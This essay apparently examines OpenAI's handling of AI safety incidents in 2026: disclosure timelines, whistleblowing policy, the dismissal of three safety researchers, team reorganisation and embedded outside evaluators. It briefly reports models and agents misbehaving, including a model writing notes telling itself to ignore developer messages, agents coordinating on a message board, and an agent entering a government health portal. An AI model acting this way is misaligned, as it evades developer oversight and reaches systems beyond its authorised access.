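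Reuters published the story on 4 September. According to Nolan, unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Gizmodo says the claim that the company had learned of the incident weeks earlier came from two anonymous sources. OpenAI told Gizmodo that "claims that our legal team discouraged investigation of the incident are false". The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident, but did not say when it had learned of it.

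The denial doesn't fully address the allegation, because it concerns lawyers and the investigation, while the employees, according to Nolan, spoke of executives wanting silence. Both accounts could be accurate if lawyers let the investigation proceed and executives wanted its results kept inside the company. Two anonymous sources are limited evidence of pressure, though OpenAI's admission supports the claim of non-disclosure. The company did file an incident report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

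If the employees' account is right, this silence differed from the others because they had an instruction to keep quiet, or something close to one. They were not waiting for a colleague to speak or unsure whether the agents' behaviour mattered. Such secrecy also harms safety inside a company, because engineers who never hear about one message board are less likely to recognise another.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, a model left instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from developers. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, set out the new procedure. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then review it and put it on one of three tracks:

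- Cases ready for disclosure become public within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation become public within 12 business days.
- Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving other organisations, take longer.

An employee who thinks that a case should be public, but whom the reviewers overrule, can take it to senior leaders.

The deadlines let staff see whether their reports led to anything. An engineer who flags an incident and sees it published two weeks later has a reason to flag the next one. The two employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring before the breach were given no such reason. OpenAI also says it will lean towards disclosure when it isn't sure how much an incident matters, so staff don't have to decide that before reporting one.

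However, the deadlines would probably not have applied to the incidents that most embarrassed the company. The Hugging Face attack and the wiki incident both involved other organisations, so reviewers would most likely have chosen the third track. In one such case, Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government about an agent that had entered a health statistics portal in June, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI could set a deadline for an initial notice in these cases, even if the full account has to wait. It already says it may publish such notices before an investigation ends.

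The right to appeal has a similar gap, because appeals go to senior leaders, and in the wiki incident senior people allegedly wanted silence. An appeal to the board's safety committee would be more useful to an employee who believes executives are the obstacle. The procedure is also voluntary, so the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

### What the written policy protects

OpenAI already had a policy on reporting when its staff saw the message board in May. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, bans retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. The ban covers subtle forms, such as deliberately isolating a colleague. Staff can use an anonymous hotline that the compliance department runs, and they may go to regulators, the police or legislators without telling the company first. OpenAI expects managers to escalate concerns promptly.

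AIWI lists the separate category for AI safety concerns and the new timetable for replies as improvements to the policy. But the policy gives this timetable only for misconduct, meaning breaches of the law or company policy. For those reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of case. For safety concerns, the policy says only that the compliance department will tell an anonymous reporter when the review has ended.

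The two reviews also have different aims. Investigators of misconduct try to establish whether someone broke a rule. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance department checks whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. This is a sensible remedy when it is unclear who should decide, and it could have alerted the security leaders who didn't know about the message board. It does less for an employee whose bosses know about a danger and have decided to accept it, because the review may only confirm that they have decided.

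The policy's definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Every employer needs an exception like this, or a poor worker could avoid criticism by filing a report. But if the product manager in the database example delays a launch over a strange log entry and his manager lowers his rating for missing the date, the company can call that performance management. The policy also offers no bonus or promotion for reporting and doesn't promise to adjust deadlines, so its only incentive is protection, which depends on whether staff believe it.

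### Three researchers and two accounts

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak worked on safety, while Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*.

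The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied that they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual explanations differ:

- Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR but gave no details, although talking to METR was his job.
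- Balesni was working on an agreement between AI companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang says that she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an error by OpenAI's IT staff had left available to her, and that she reported it within minutes.

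OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a note, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces. They wrote that an investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," they added, and they said the company forgives good-faith mistakes. They did not publish the evidence, saying that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

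In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), Alex Turner and Amber Scorah take the researchers' side. They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with outside evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly sharing it. The three help AI whistleblowers, so they are advocates, but their account of the researchers' claims is consistent with the news coverage. The link between the dismissals and the Hugging Face investigation is less certain than their article implies. Korbak says METR came up at his dismissal, but the Journal did not connect the dismissals to that investigation, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* points out.

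The two sides agree on more of the facts than their statements suggest. By their own accounts, Wang opened an email not meant for her, Balesni passed material to outsiders and Korbak talked to METR. The three disagree with OpenAI about whether this was authorised and how serious it was. That can't be settled without the company's internal procedures and the investigators' findings, neither of which is public.

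Some evidence favours OpenAI's claim that it did not punish criticism as such. All three employees had posted about AI risk on X in the weeks before their dismissal. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and pleased that he was allowed to say so. The company evidently tolerated this for about three weeks. But a company can tolerate an employee's opinions on social media and still object when he gives evaluators information that might embarrass it, so the posts don't establish why OpenAI dismissed Korbak.

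OpenAI also had reasons to be strict about information. On 13 October the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Some employees had complained since before ChatGPT's release in 2022 that too many people could see the company's secrets, and tighter rules would address that complaint. But the arrest came after the dismissals and has no known connection with them.

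### What colleagues may conclude

The researchers wrote in their letter that communications about the dismissals "have made our former colleagues afraid to speak" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). The researchers are in dispute with OpenAI, so they are not neutral witnesses, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who remain. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, because the remaining staff can't see the evidence either.

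An engineer who trusts OpenAI's account will conclude that she must follow the rules on confidential information but can otherwise speak as before. If she believes the researchers instead, she will conclude that she can be dismissed for dealing with outside evaluators, even when that is part of her job. If she can't tell which account is right, she may avoid anything that resembles what the three did, including some conversations that OpenAI wants its staff to have.

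Even a small perceived risk of dismissal can deter reporting. In the volunteer's dilemma with six observers, if the harm to the reporter is 0.1 times the benefit each observer gets from a report, the chance that nobody reports is 6.3%. Suppose each observer now sees a 1 in 200 risk that reporting will get her dismissed, and considers losing her job 20 times as bad as the benefit is good. The expected harm rises to 0.2 times the benefit, and the chance that nobody reports more than doubles, to 14.5%.

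This calculation applies to an internal report only if staff think the dismissals show how OpenAI treats internal reports. OpenAI insists that they don't, and the known dispute is about contact with outsiders. The written policy protects people who go to public authorities but lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. An employee who discusses an anomaly with METR, a private organisation, is therefore safe only if the company has authorised the conversation, and Korbak and OpenAI disagree about how far such an authorisation went.

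Korbak's successor will probably want written approval before telling investigators anything awkward. That would protect them, but it would slow an investigation and let their managers decide what the investigators hear. OpenAI could reduce the problem by publishing examples of what staff may share with an approved evaluator and naming a person who can answer questions about unclear cases within a day.

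In aviation's ASAP programmes, people from outside management help to judge whether an error was honest. OpenAI investigated and judged its researchers itself. Its research leaders say they forgive good-faith mistakes, and Wang's account, if accurate, describes such a mistake followed by a prompt report. Her colleagues can't know whether the company found something worse or broke its own principle. An independent reviewer could inform the remaining staff while protecting everyone's privacy, by examining the evidence in confidence and publishing only whether it supported the decision.

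### Changing teams and a culture of optimism

Staff also need to know whom to tell about safety incidents, and OpenAI's safety organisation changed repeatedly in 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, and moved senior members to other teams, according to Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026). OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

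Both descriptions could fit the same reorganisation, in which the work continues but the people who do it are no longer in one group. An employee worried about a hacking or biological risk now has an obvious place to report it. But agents that cooperate through a message board belong to none of the three fields, and an employee who noticed them would have to know to go to Jain. Her predecessor as safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, so anyone who relied on knowing him personally would have had to find a new contact.

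David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in the autumn, after the dismissals, and explained why in The Atlantic. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. He blamed a culture that begins with optimism about solving problems as they arise, and wanted AI companies to draw more on safety expertise from other fields. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

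Robinson was well placed to see how the company prepared its launches, but this is one person's judgment, and it is about pace and overconfidence rather than retaliation. It is still relevant to how the new rules will work, because a responder who expects colleagues to fix whatever goes wrong will find it easy to call an alert false. Under the 30-minute rule she must assume the alert is real, and managers who share the optimism Robinson describes may be impatient with her for doing so.

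Some employees who had spent years warning about information security came away from talks with leaders and the board believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors, according to NDTV. In August, after the break-in, a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, one source said. Staff may conclude that it takes a public disaster, rather than a warning, to get engineers reassigned, which would discourage them from raising concerns again. OpenAI could counter this by telling employees which of their earlier concerns led to the new work.

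### Letting outsiders in

Anthropic was the first to pledge to place independent evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because the evaluators get only the access each evaluation needs.

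That access includes talks with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. These conversations with outsiders are authorised, so staff who take part should face less of the uncertainty that surrounds the dismissals. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. It may publish information based on what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

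The restriction protects the company from the publication of rumours and mistakes, but it also means an engineer who tells Apollo about an ignored warning can't be sure the public will learn what the warning was. A documented warning is more likely to become public because Apollo may be able to find the alert or log entry itself, so staff have a reason to write down what they see when they see it.

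Apollo will look mainly at the models, including whether any have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. OpenAI could also use the findings to measure how well its staff report, by checking what share of any attempts Apollo finds had already been flagged by employees. It could publish this share without naming anyone, and repeat the measurement a year later to see whether staff had become more or less willing to report.
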